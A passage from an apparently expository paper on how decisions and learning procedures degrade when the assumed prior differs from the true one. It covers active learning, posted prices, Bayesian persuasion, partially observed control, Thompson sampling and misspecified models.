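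Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, report a sharper criterion, due to Salinetti, for the case where the assumed prior stays fixed and the true prior approaches it. Under a mild continuity condition on the loss, a problem is stable exactly when near-optimal decisions stay within a bounded range for every such sequence of true priors. Stanca's version of the squared-error example does not meet this requirement because the best guess goes to infinity.

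Kadane and Srinivasan study decisions made after seeing data and assume that the loss multiplied by the likelihood is bounded. Squared error can satisfy this condition even though it is unbounded on its own. Suppose we measure θ once, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and read 0. That reading is e^5000 times less likely if θ is 100 than if θ is 0, so a small amount of prior probability at 100 has almost no effect on the posterior mean.

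Stanca calls a decision problem robust if, whenever priors converge to the chooser's own, the highest expected utility attainable under them converges to the highest attainable under the chooser's. This holds if the available acts are bounded, continuous in the state and form a compact set, which roughly means that finitely many of them can approximate all the others to any accuracy. Dividing savings between a safe asset and a risky one meets these conditions if the risky asset's return is bounded and continuous in the state, but guessing an arbitrary real number under squared error does not.

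The best attainable value can change with the prior without any loss from choosing badly. If only one act is available, for example, its expected utility can change with the prior, but there is no wrong choice to make. The change in value and the loss are connected because, for a bounded and continuous act, the expected utility of the old choice also converges. If it converges to the same number as the best attainable value, the loss from keeping the old choice goes to zero.

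Stanca also finds how fast the best value changes when a small share h of the probability moves from the original prior to another distribution. If the problem is robust and has a unique best act, the best value initially changes at the same rate as that act's value. The act's value is linear in h, so the loss from sticking with the act is small even compared with h. This explains why the loss under squared error on a bounded interval shrinks with the square of the distance, while the loss from the coin bets, which tie for best, shrinks in direct proportion to it.

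### Finding the true labelling with the fewest queries

In one version of active learning, which Cuong and colleagues call the *minimum-cost problem*, the payoff does not depend on the prior. The program queries labels until it has identified the true labelling, and tries to use as few queries as possible, rather than maximising a utility within a fixed budget. It starts from a list of hypotheses that may be much shorter than the list of all labellings, and stops when only one is left.

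Write c(π, h) for the number of queries that policy π makes when h is true. The average cost under a prior p is

c_p(π) = Σ_h p(h) · c(π, h)

The list of hypotheses is fixed, and a policy must be able to identify every hypothesis on it, including any with probability zero. The cost c(π, h) therefore does not depend on the prior, and the average cost is linear in the prior.

Practical procedures for this problem have guarantees in the form of a factor r(p) ≥ 1, which may depend on the prior: the policy costs on average at most r(p) times the least possible. Theorem 4 of the 2016 paper assumes that no policy ever needs more than K queries, and states that

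c_p0(A(p1)) ≤ r(p1) · min_π c_p0(π) + (r(p1) + 1) · K · d

Changing the prior changes the average cost of a fixed policy by Σ_h [p0(h) − p1(h)] · c(π, h), whose absolute value is at most K · d. The four steps that proved Theorem 1 then prove this theorem, with the inequalities reversed, r(p1) in place of α, and K in place of L + M. For an exact procedure, r = 1, so the penalty is 2K · d. With at least two hypotheses, every cost lies between 1 and K, so the linear argument reduces the penalty to (K − 1) · d.

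When the prior is badly wrong, no algorithm can avoid all of the resulting loss. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024) studies searches of a sorted list where the algorithm is given a predicted distribution of the target's position. Suppose the prediction spreads its probability evenly over η positions, but the target is always at one particular position among them. The algorithm does not know which, so for at least one position it needs a number of comparisons proportional to log η, as ordinary binary search would. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (2026) proves a similar bound for searching trees, where the number of steps also grows with a measure of how much the tree branches.

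### A guarantee that weakens as the prior improves

The factor in Theorem 4 is r(p1), calculated from the assumed prior, and for a popular algorithm it behaves oddly. The algorithm is *generalised binary search*, which is the same as maximum Gibbs error when there are two possible labels. Cuong and colleagues use the factor

r(p) = ln(1/min_h p(h)) + 1

The 20 ranked scans have 21 equally likely labellings, to which we add one unusual labelling with true probability 0. The assumed prior gives this labelling a small probability δ and scales the others down, so the true and assumed priors are 2δ apart.

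| δ | Distance between the priors | Factor for generalised binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 14.8 |
| 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−12 | 28.6 |

The guarantee in Theorem 4 weakens as the assumed prior approaches the true one. Its additive penalty goes to zero, because δ shrinks faster than ln(1/δ) grows, but the factor multiplying the best cost goes to infinity. An exact procedure avoids this because its factor is always 1.

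The formula's 2011 proof is also flawed, as other researchers found and Harris and Nagarajan (2024) recount in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*. The 2017 revision of *Adaptive Submodularity* squares the factor, but Harris and Nagarajan show that the general theorem behind the squared version is also false. In their counterexample, the formula implies that the greedy policy is optimal, but the policy costs at least 1.15 times the optimum, and 1.3 times in a variant they found by computer. The counterexample concerns a broader covering problem, so it does not by itself refute the factor for finding a labelling.

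Theorem 4 is unaffected because it holds for any valid factor. With two possible labels, Dasgupta's 2004 factor of 4 ln(1/min p) can replace the doubtful one, but it also grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

*Adaptive Submodularity* describes a remedy from Kosaraju and colleagues that deliberately changes the prior. Given m hypotheses, it raises every probability below 1/m² to that level, rescales, and runs the algorithm on the result. The affected hypotheses then have a combined probability of at most 1/m. If every query rules out at least one hypothesis, no search takes more than m queries, so the change adds at most one to any policy's average number of queries. The smallest probability is now at least 1/(m² + m), so the modified prior gives a better guarantee, which depends on m instead of δ.

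In *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) remove the smallest probability from the bound without changing the prior. Their policy asks the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses, and they prove that it is within a factor of 8(1 + ln m) of the optimum for every prior, where m is the number of hypotheses. With 22 hypotheses this factor is 32.7. Dasgupta's factor, which depends on the smallest probability δ, is 18.4 at δ = 0.01 and 55.3 at δ = 0.000001.

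Their rule counts hypotheses equally, like the utility in Theorem 3, but the list of hypotheses does not change with the prior, and the count only guides the search. The score is the number of queries, so Theorem 4 applies and limits how much a change in the prior can hurt performance.

### When the prior decides what is possible

Cuong and colleagues exclude the worst-case version of the minimum-cost problem from their positive results because even an exact algorithm can fail in it. Suppose the true prior puts all its probability on one labelling, while the assumed prior gives every labelling positive probability. Under the true prior, the labelling is already known, so the algorithm needs no queries. Under the assumed prior, it must query the whole pool, which means 20 queries for 20 scans, however little probability that prior gives to the other labellings.

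Much of the apparent contrast between averages and worst cases comes from the stopping rule. The program can make 0 queries only if it may stop once a single hypothesis has positive probability. Theorem 4 requires it to continue until a single hypothesis is left on a fixed list. Under the more lenient rule, the average case is fragile too, because the program with the assumed prior still makes 20 queries when the truth is the one labelling that the true prior allows. Under the stricter rule, with all labellings on the list, every policy needs 20 queries whatever the prior, so assuming the wrong prior adds none.

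A small change in the prior can affect the worst case much more than the average if we keep the stricter rule but take the maximum only over hypotheses with positive probability. In the example with 20 ranked scans and a fixed list of 21 labellings, if the true prior gives probability 1 to there being no tumour, one query about the largest shadow is enough to confirm it. If the assumed prior instead gives each of the other 20 labellings a probability of one in a billion, the maximum covers all 21, and the best achievable worst case becomes five queries. An exact procedure may then halve the list at each step, taking four or five queries to establish that there is no tumour. A procedure that minimises the average number of queries still asks about the largest shadow first, because the other labellings together contribute almost nothing to the average.

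The collapse disappears if the maximum covers the whole list. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) defines worst-case cost this way and gives an algorithm whose cost stays below 3.65 · log2 n times the optimum for n hypotheses. The algorithm takes no prior as input, so errors in the prior cannot affect it.

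## What counts as a small change in the prior

Whether a procedure is fragile depends on how we measure a change in the prior. The ℓ1 distance compares the probabilities two priors give each state and ignores how far apart the states are. Suppose one prior puts all its probability on a parcel weighing 1 kg and another puts all of it on 1.001 kg. Their ℓ1 distance is 2, the maximum, and it would still be 2 if the second weight were 500 kg.

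This is too strict for some purposes. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, consider an engineer whose formula for a noiseless machine is slightly wrong. As the formula improves, its predictions approach the truth, but the distance stays at 2 until the predictions are exactly right.

### Distances that depend on how far probability moves

A sequence of priors *converges weakly* to a prior p if the average of every bounded continuous function under those priors converges to its average under p. This allows all the probability to move a short distance, because a continuous function changes little over a short distance. It also allows a small share of the probability to move any distance, because the function's bound limits the effect on the average.

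The Wasserstein distance, W1, multiplies each share of probability by the distance it moves. The table compares the measures as n grows.

| Change in the prior | ℓ1 distance | Wasserstein distance | Weak convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the probability moves from 1 to 1 − 1/n | 2 | 1/n | Yes |
| A share 1/n moves from 0 to 1 | 2/n | 1/n | Yes |
| A share 1/n moves from 0 to n | 2/n | 1 | Yes |

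Neither distance is stricter in every case. If no two states are more than R apart, W1 is at most R/2 times the ℓ1 distance, as Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) note in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*. If all states are at least r apart, W1 is at least r/2 times the ℓ1 distance, because any probability that moves must move at least r.

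Both conditions hold in active learning. If the distance between two labellings of 20 scans is the number of scans on which they differ, then distinct labellings are at least r = 1 and at most R = 20 apart. The W1 distance between two priors therefore lies between half their ℓ1 distance and 10 times it. This means the counting utility is fragile by either measure, and the theorems for Lipschitz utilities hold under either with different constants. The choice of measure matters when states can be arbitrarily close together or arbitrarily far apart.

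### Duality, and payoffs that are Lipschitz in the state

Suppose a payoff u changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. Moving a share t of the probability a distance r then changes the expected payoff by at most K · r · t. If we add this up over the cheapest way of turning the assumed prior into the true one, the distances average to W1, so

|Σ_s p0(s) · u(s) − Σ_s p1(s) · u(s)| ≤ K · W1

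By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W1 is the largest amount by which the average of a function with slope at most 1 can differ between the two priors, so no smaller bound can hold for every payoff of this kind.

If each action's payoff satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the same K, the four steps that proved Theorem 1 show that an exact procedure loses at most 2K · W1. The payoffs need not be bounded. Two bets on a share price attain this limit. One pays K for each unit the price rises and charges K for each unit it falls, and the other does the reverse. If the assumed prior gives probability 1 to the price not moving, the bets have equal expected payoffs. If the price then falls by w, a procedure that chose the bet on a rise gets −Kw, while the other bet would have paid Kw.

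The Wasserstein distance W1 bounds the extra loss under squared error, even though squared error is not Lipschitz in the state on the whole real line. The extra loss is again the squared difference between the true and assumed means. The identity function has slope 1, so by duality the means differ by at most W1, and the extra loss is at most W1². The stray probability that made squared error unstable keeps W1 near 1, so it is not a small change by this measure.

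### A price slightly above the buyer's value

Suppose a seller is certain that a buyer values a good at exactly 1. The buyer accepts any price up to that value, so the best price is 1. If the true value is 1 − ε, for any ε > 0 however small, the buyer refuses and the seller earns nothing, although a price of 1 − ε would have earned 1 − ε.

The Wasserstein distance between the priors is ε, so the exact choice is fragile under that measure. Their ℓ1 distance is 2, and an error that is small in ℓ1 reduces the seller's expected revenue only slightly. For example, if 1% of buyers value the good at less than 1, the ℓ1 distance is 0.02 and the price of 1 still earns 0.99 on average. Revenue, like the payoff from sending a lorry across the bridge, is Lipschitz in the prior under the ℓ1 distance. It is not Lipschitz in the state, because it jumps when the buyer's value crosses the price.

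If the seller lowers the price to 1 − η, the buyer still buys whenever ε is at most η, but the seller loses η in revenue if the buyer would have paid 1. If the seller knows that all buyers have the same value, and that it is within 0.0001 of 1, a markdown of 0.0001 is enough. But a Wasserstein distance of 0.0001 also allows 1% of buyers to value the good 0.01 less, or 10% to value it 0.001 less.

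A markdown of 0.01 limits the seller's loss in all these cases. At most 1% of the probability can have moved more than 0.01, so at least 99% of buyers accept a price of 0.99, and the seller earns at least 0.9801. The seller can't earn more than the average value of the good at any price, and that average is at most 1.0001, so the markdown leaves the seller at most 0.02 below the best possible revenue.

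By the same calculation, a markdown of √w limits the loss to 2√w when the Wasserstein distance is w. No other markdown guarantees a loss much below √w. A larger markdown loses more than √w if every buyer values the good at 1. With a smaller markdown η, a share w/η of buyers may value the good at just under 1 − η, and losing them reduces revenue by about w/η, which is more than √w. The price of 1 can lose all revenue at any positive distance. The discounted price loses little when w is small, although its loss shrinks more slowly than w.

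The danger comes from many buyers having the same value. If values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best price is 0.5 and it earns 0.25. Lowering every value by 0.01 reduces the share of buyers who accept that price from 50% to 49%. The price of 0.5 then earns 0.245, and the new best price, 0.495, earns only 0.000025 more.

### A step at an atom, and a loss with one capped side

Kadane and Chuang give a similar example with a choice between two actions. In terms of the bridge that collapses under more than 40 tonnes, suppose that diverting a lorry that could have crossed carries a loss of 1 and sending an overweight one carries a loss of 9. Sending the lorry is then better when the probability of a load of at most 40 tonnes exceeds 0.9.

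Suppose the assumed prior gives probability 0.8 to a load of 30 tonnes and 0.2 to a load of exactly 40 tonnes. The dispatcher sends the lorry, expecting no loss. If the heavier load is really 40.001 tonnes, the expected loss is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 from sending the lorry and 0.8 from diverting it. A Wasserstein error of 0.0002 tonnes in the prior therefore makes the dispatcher's expected loss 1 higher than it would have been from diverting.

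This instability requires a lump of probability, or *atom*, exactly at the 40-tonne step. Without one, moving probability a short distance could not carry much of it across the step. The atom must also be large enough to change the decision. Kadane and Chuang show that the problem is unstable exactly when the critical probability, here 0.9, lies strictly between the probability of a load below 40 tonnes and that of a load of at most 40 tonnes. If loads below 40 tonnes had probability 0.95, sending would be right wherever the other 0.05 fell.

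Another of their examples has no jump. The loss is 1 per unit for an underestimate, and 1 per unit up to a maximum of 1 for an overestimate. A shop might face this loss if it pays for every unit it runs short but can return any surplus for a capped fee. Suppose the shop is certain there will be no demand and orders nothing, but there is a 1% chance of demand for 200 units. Ordering nothing costs 2 on average, which is 1.01 more than the 0.99 it would cost on average to order 200.

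If the chance is 1/n and the demand is 2n, the extra loss is 1 + 1/n. It never falls below 1, even though the ℓ1 distance between the priors, 2/n, shrinks to zero and the true priors converge weakly to the assumed one. Under the Wasserstein distance W1, the change is not small, because moving probability 1/n a distance of 2n always contributes 2. The loss is Lipschitz in the state with K = 1, so the extra loss is at most 2 · W1 and must go to zero when W1 does.

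The next table shows which kinds of small error keep the loss small.

| Decision problem | Small ℓ1 distance | Small Wasserstein distance | Weak convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price, or the bridge | Small loss | Loss can stay large | Loss can stay large |
| Loss capped on one side | Loss can stay large | Small loss | Loss can stay large |
| Squared error on the real line | Loss can stay large | Small loss | Loss can stay large |
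| Absolute error | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss |

### Persuading a judge who knows the true prior

In *Bayesian persuasion*, a sender chooses what a receiver will learn, and the receiver then acts. The standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that returns one of two reports, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

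Suppose the probability of guilt is 0.3. The best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. An incriminating report then has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and half of these reports concern guilty defendants. The judge is indifferent and convicts, so the conviction rate is 0.6.

Suppose the true probability of guilt is 0.29, and the judge knows this but the prosecutor does not. An incriminating report raises the probability of guilt to 0.488, so the judge always acquits. The prosecutor gets 0 instead of the attainable 0.58. The ℓ1 distance between the priors is only 0.02, and the prosecutor would also get 0 at any true probability below 0.3, so the choice is fragile under both distances.

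Posted prices are safe under small ℓ1 changes in the prior because a buyer's response depends only on the state. But the judge's response depends on the prior, so the prosecutor's payoff for a given investigation and defendant does too. This payoff is not Lipschitz in the prior, because it drops from 1 to 0 as the prior falls below 0.3. If the true probability were 0.29 but the judge still believed 0.3, the same investigation would convict with probability 0.594, and the prosecutor would lose nothing.

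An investigation designed for a prior of 0.29 incriminates an innocent defendant with probability 29/71. If the true prior is 0.3, the judge still convicts with probability 0.586, which is 0.014 below the optimum. But if the prosecutor designs the investigation for a prior slightly above 0.3, the judge never convicts.

The rate of 0.6 also relies on the judge convicting when indifferent. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) has the sender assume that ties go against her. This makes little difference to what she can attain. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) cites a result that persuasion is generically robust to tie-breaking, and in the example, the prosecutor can get arbitrarily close to 0.6 by incriminating innocent defendants slightly less often. The best attainable rate also changes gradually with the prior, from 0.6 at a prior of 0.3 to 0.58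 at 0.29, but this does not protect an investigation that the prosecutor has already chosen.

Li and Lin (2024), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, repair such a scheme by shifting the belief that each recommendation produces towards one at which the recommended action is strictly best. They then reveal the true state with a small probability so that the beliefs average out to the prior again, and merge these revelations into the recommendations. If the ℓ1 error ε is small enough, the repaired scheme works for every prior within ε of the estimate. Its value is at most 14ε/(m²g) below the best attainable, where m is a lower bound on the probability of each state and g is a margin by which each action can be strictly best at some belief.

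If the judge gains 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one, then g = 1. With m = 0.29, the bound is about 166ε, which exceeds 1 at ε = 0.02 and is too weak to be useful. But a prosecutor who estimates the probability of guilt at 0.3 and designs the investigation for 0.29 loses at most about 0.028 if the true probability is between 0.29 and 0.31.

In other work, the sender chooses the signal that does best against the least favourable prior in a set. *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) describes a 2022 model by Kosterina in which the sender knows only the set that contains the receiver's prior. In Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the set contains every prior that could explain the past actions of people with the receiver's preferences.

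Li and Lin object that a worst-case signal can do badly when the actual prior is not the worst one. If the prosecutor knows only that the probability of guilt is between 0.2 and 0.4, the safe choice is the investigation designed for 0.2. If the true probability is 0.4, that investigation leads to conviction with probability 0.55, while one designed for 0.4 would achieve 0.8.

The sender can instead learn the prior from receivers' reactions over many rounds. The jump that makes persuasion fragile helps here, because each reaction shows whether the prior lies above or below a guess. The total loss over T rounds then grows only like log T, compared with at least √T for a sender who estimates the prior from observed states. When the receiver has two actions, as the judge does, the loss grows like log log T.

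*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) treats errors in the prior together with errors in the receiver's preferences and in the signalling device. To the sender, all three make the receiver seem to act slightly suboptimally. It is then no longer possible to use the usual simplification, in which each signal recommends an action and the receiver follows it.

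### Acting on a sensor reading

In *partially observed control*, a controller acts on sensor readings and never sees the state directly. The cost may be Lipschitz in the state for each fixed action, but a policy chooses the action from the reading. If the reading jumps when the state changes slightly, the duality bound fails.

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, give an example in which a controller must guess a number using a sensor that reports only whether the number is below 1/2. The goal is to minimize the expected squared error. Under the assumed prior, the number is equally likely to be 1/2 − 1/n or 1, so the sensor distinguishes the two cases and the expected error is 0. Under the true prior, the number is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, and both give the same reading. The best guess is then 3/4, with an expected error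 of 1/16. A controller that uses the assumed prior guesses 1 instead, and its expected error is 1/8, twice the minimum. These errors are the same for every n, even though the Wasserstein distance between the two priors, 1/(2n), shrinks to zero as n grows.

Another of their sensors passes on the exact number half the time and otherwise reads 0. The true prior makes 0 and 1 equally likely, while the assumed one replaces 0 with 1/n. Under the assumed prior, a reading of 0 can only mean that the sensor failed, so the controller guesses about 1/2. Under the true prior, 0 is also a correct reading for half of all cases, so the best guess is 1/3. For large n, the assumed prior promises a cost of about 1/8, the wrong policy actually costs about 3/16, and the best policy costs 1/6. (The paper prints 3/16 as the limit of the promised cost, but this is the cost of the wrong policy under the true prior.)

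*Setwise convergence* is stricter than weak convergence, but it is still not enough. It requires the probability of every event to converge to its true value, but the probabilities may converge much more slowly for some events than for others. Kara and Yüksel let the true prior be uniform between 0 and 1, while the assumed prior divides that range into 2n equal strips and puts all its probability in alternate ones. As n grows, the probability of any fixed event approaches its true value, but the ℓ1 distance stays at 1 because the event "the number is in an empty strip" changes with n.

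The sensor in this example reports the number half the time and otherwise gives a random reading. A controller that uses the assumed prior treats readings in the empty strips as noise and gives the others a 2/3 chance of being correct, although every reading has a 1/2 chance. Its loss approaches 2/27, about 19% above the lowest attainable loss of 1/16.

None of this can happen if the ℓ1 distance between the priors goes to zero. When costs lie between 0 and C, Kara and Yüksel prove that the best attainable cost changes by at most C times the ℓ1 distance, and that using the policy that is optimal for the wrong prior loses at most twice that. If the problem continues indefinitely and costs are discounted by a factor β < 1 at each step, both bounds are multiplied by 1/(1 − β). These results don't require the cost or the sensor to be continuous.

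Weak convergence is enough if the distribution of readings changes continuously, in total variation, as the state changes. Kara and Yüksel also require bounded, continuous costs, a compact set of actions and, in multi-step problems, a next-state distribution that depends continuously on the current state and action. The two sensors for which weak convergence was not enough both fail the condition on readings. A sensor that adds Gaussian noise satisfies it because nearby states produce nearly the same distribution of readings, so no policy can respond very differently to them.

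If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the cost lies between 0 and C and changes by at most K per unit of the state, the expected cost of any one-step policy changes by at most K + 0.4 · C/σ per unit. By duality, the policy optimized for the wrong prior loses at most 2(K + 0.4 · C/σ) · W1. For squared error between 0 and 1, K is 2 and C is 1, so the bound is 12 · W1 at σ = 0.1 and about 800 · W1 at σ = 0.001. The guarantee weakens as the sensor becomes more precise, even though a perfect sensor would make the prior irrelevant.

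These conditions matter whenever a controller estimates the prior from a sample. As the sample grows, its distribution converges weakly to the true one with probability 1, but it never converges in total variation if the true distribution is continuous. More data therefore brings the controller's cost to the best attainable if the sensor is Gaussian, but this is not guaranteed in general if the sensor jumps.

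Demirci and colleagues obtained explicit rates for problems with many steps. Let R be the length of the range of states, and suppose that a change of size x in the current state changes the distribution of the next one by at most αx in ℓ1 distance. Let δ be the least overlap between the distributions of readings from any two states, where 1 means that the readings carry no information. The expected gap between two beliefs, in Wasserstein distance, then grows at each step by at most a factor of

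κ = αR(3 − 2δ)/2

If βκ is below 1 and the cost changes by at most K per unit change in the state, the best attainable cost changes by at most K/(1 − βκ) times the Wasserstein distance between the priors. This can hold even if the sensor's readings jump as the state changes, because the controller takes its first action before any reading, and the system's randomness then blurs the state before the first reading.

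If the controller takes a reading before its first action, the bound on its loss from a wrong prior uses the ℓ1 distance d instead:

loss ≤ K · R · (2 − δ) · d/(1 − βκ)²

With K = R = 1 and α = δ = 0.5, κ is 0.5, and the newer bound is 5.0 · d at β = 0.9 and 5.9 · d at β = 0.99. For costs between 0 and 1, the 2018 bound is 20 · d and 200 · d at the same values of β. The newer bound grows only slightly as β rises because the influence of the starting state fades with each step.

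The Wasserstein distance cannot replace d in this second bound. Suppose the controller with the two-valued sensor faces a new number at each later step, drawn independently of the earlier ones. Then α = 0, so the starting state has no effect after one step, but the controller still loses 1/16 on its first action, however close the priors are in Wasserstein distance.

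## Decisions made in many steps, and beliefs after rare observations

In the control problems above, randomness gradually wipes out the influence of the starting state, so an error in the prior matters less with each step. In a bandit problem, the unknown average rewards stay the same throughout, and a wrong prior can affect every choice.

### An exact planner's loss grows with the number of steps

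Suppose a learner acts H times, receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A policy is still a rule for choosing the next action from what the learner has observed, so we can score it as a whole. Write R(π, h) for the expected total reward of policy π when h is the true environment. This total lies between 0 and H and does not depend on the prior, so the value of the policy is

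V_p(π) = Σ_h p(h) · R(π, h)

This is ordinary expected utility, with a whole policy in place of a single action and a largest payoff of M = H. The linear argument then says that an exact procedure loses at most H · d. If ε is the total variation distance between the priors, then d = 2ε and

loss ≤ 2Hε

With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, an exact planner loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 100.

The bound needs no extra term for belief updating, because updating is part of the policy. Bayes' rule gives no posterior after a history that the assumed prior rules out, so an exact planner may then take any action. But the true probability of reaching such a history is at most ε, and the bound already covers this case.

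The loss reaches 2Hε when the first choice cannot be changed. In the earlier example of the two coin bets, suppose the coin lands only once and the right bet then gives a reward of 1 at every step. An exact planner may again bet on heads and lose 2Hε. If it can switch sides after each reward, the first reward shows how the coin landed and the loss is only 2ε.

Feedback helps less when the assumed prior gives the planner no reason to seek it. Suppose a standard treatment earns 0.001 per patient. A new treatment has a 0.01 probability of working, in which case it earns 1 per patient, and otherwise it earns nothing. The assumed prior rules out that the new treatment works, so an exact planner never tries it and earns 0.1 over 100 patients. Trying it once and continuing if it works would earn about 1.1 on average. The loss of about 1.0 is half the bound of 2, but about 90% of what the planner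 could have earned.

### Thompson sampling

Exact planning is usually intractable, so many systems use *Thompson sampling*. At each step, the learner draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the average rewards of the actions differ by at most 1, the expected reward changes by at most

2H²ε

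if Thompson sampling runs on the assumed prior instead of the true one. For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, this is 20, a hundred times the exact planner's bound.

An exact planner's actions may also change completely after a small change in the prior. But it maximises value, and the value of every fixed policy moves by at most Hε, so whatever it switches to must be nearly as good. Thompson sampling does not maximise value, so the proof has to limit the change in its behaviour:

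- At any step, the chance that the two versions choose differently is at most the total variation distance between their posteriors, if we couple their random draws as closely as possible.
- Averaged over the histories that the learner may see, the distance between the posteriors is at most 2ε.
- Over H steps, the two versions therefore part ways with probability at most 2Hε.
- Once they have parted, up to H units of reward are at stake.

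The chance that a wrong prior changes the learner's actions can build up over many steps. In a small example, the first arm gives an average reward of 1/2 and the second always gives 0, but the assumed prior puts probability ε on the second arm always giving 1. Pulling the first arm reveals nothing about the second, so the learner has probability ε of drawing the mistaken hypothesis at each step until it pulls the second arm. With ε = 0.001, the probability that it does so within 100 steps is 0.095. The learner loses little reward here, because a single pull of the second arm reveals the mistake.

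Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem to show that H² is the right order in the worst case. Among a very large number of arms, one gives a reward of almost 1 and the others give almost nothing. Pulling one extra arm reveals which one is good. This extra arm has probability ε of being the best arm under the true prior and probability zero under the assumed prior. Thompson sampling only pulls arms that could be best, so it never pulls the extra arm under the assumed prior. Under the true prior, it pulls the extra arm with probability about ε at each step and then collects almost 1 on every remaining step. The difference in expected total reward is about H²ε/2.

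This example also shows why we cannot compare the two bounds directly. The following values are for 100 steps, a million ordinary arms and ε = 0.0001.

| Method | Prior it uses | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | True | About 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling | Assumed | Almost 0 |
| Exact planning | Either | About 99 |

The exact planner pulls the extra arm immediately, because the information is worth far more than one step's reward. The bound 2Hε compares the exact planner with the best policy, which earns about 99, while the bound 2H²ε compares Thompson sampling with a correctly informed version of itself, which earns 0.5.

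The same gap appeared in a 2021 simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues with 20 arms and 10 steps per task. Four arms quickly revealed the task but never gave high rewards, so Thompson sampling did not pull them. A method that looked one step ahead pulled them first. With the correct prior, this method collected much more reward than any version of Thompson sampling.

In problems like the one with the extra arm, Thompson sampling can obtain an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value, so it is not α-approximate for any positive α and Theorem 1 does not apply to it. It therefore needs the separate bound, which also extends to other methods that choose from a few posterior draws. With n draws per step, the bound becomes 2nH²ε.

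Simchowitz and colleagues warn that no such bound covers every Bayesian algorithm. An algorithm might always pull a certain arm if the prior gives any probability to that arm being best. Raising that probability from zero to one in a billion can then change every action. The rewards do not depend on the prior, so the algorithm causes this change, not the utility. The positive theorems exclude such an algorithm because it does not guarantee any fraction of the best value under the prior it receives.

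Some recent systems have no explicit prior and use a model trained to predict the next outcome. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, generate complete sequences of future outcomes from such a model and choose actions as if one of these sequences were real. They prove that the model's prediction loss controls the regret, which is the reward lost relative to the best action. The prediction must be good over whole sequences, because a learner that uses only the probability of the next outcome cannot tell when exploring is worthwhile. For example, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both give heads probability 1/2 on the next toss, but only for the second coin does that toss reveal all later ones.

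### Wrong models that choose their own data

The bounds so far assume that the true environment is on the learner's list. If it is not, the total variation distance between the true and assumed priors is 1. Both bounds are then uninformative, and more data may not help.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling with two arms and two models of their rewards, both of which may be wrong. Suppose model V predicts an average reward of 2 from the first arm and 0 from the second, model G predicts the reverse, and the noise is Gaussian. The learner pulls the first arm when it draws V and the second when it draws G.

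If the true averages are 1.5 and 1.2, each model looks better when the learner follows it, since both averages are closer to 2 than to 0. Dai and colleagues call this the *self-confirming* case. The learner eventually settles on one model, and which one depends on chance. If it settles on G, it loses 0.3 per step forever.

If the true averages are 0.9 and 0.5, following either model produces evidence against it. In this *self-defeating* case, beliefs never settle. Each pull of the first arm moves the log-odds towards G by 0.2 on average, and each pull of the second moves them towards V by 1. These shifts balance only if the learner pulls the second, worse arm one time in six, which lowers the average reward by 0.067 per step indefinitely.

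In the remaining case, one model fits better whichever arm the learner pulls, and beliefs converge to it. The total loss therefore grows either in proportion to the number of steps or more slowly, depending on how the models' errors are related to the actions they recommend.

Active learning has the same feedback, because it uses the model once to select the data and again to fit them. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* splits the resulting squared prediction error into three parts:

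total error = error of the best model on the list + distance of the fitted model from that best one + 2 × interaction

The interaction is positive when the two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative when they tend to cancel. For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The best line is y = x − 1/6, with an average squared error of 1/180. If the slope and intercept are very uncertain, the most informative places to measure are x = 0 and x = 1. With more measurements there, the fitted line approaches y = x, whose average squared error is 1/30, six times as large. The average squared difference between the two lines adds 1/36 to the best line's error, and the interaction is zero, as it always is for linear regression fitted in this way.

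This bias cannot arise from a wrong prior over complete labellings, which can waste the budget but cannot eliminate the truth.

### How far two posteriors can drift apart

So far we have judged policies before any data arrive. Beliefs after a particular observation can be much more sensitive. Let L(h) be the probability of the data D under hypothesis h, and let p(D) = Σ_h p(h) · L(h) be their overall probability under the prior p. Bayes' rule gives p(h|D) = p(h) · L(h)/p(D), and likewise for another prior q. Subtracting one posterior from the other gives

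p(h|D) − q(h|D) = [p(h) − q(h)] · L(h)/p(D) + q(h|D) · [q(D) − p(D)]/p(D)

Now take absolute values and sum over the hypotheses. No L(h) exceeds 1, so the first term contributes at most ‖p − q‖/p(D). The posterior q(h|D) sums to 1, and q(D) differs from p(D) by at most ‖p − q‖, so the second term contributes at most the same amount. Therefore

ℓ1 distance between the posteriors ≤ 2‖p − q‖/p(D)

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) proves this bound in general spaces, and *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches* (Wang and Gorodetsky, 2025) halves it.

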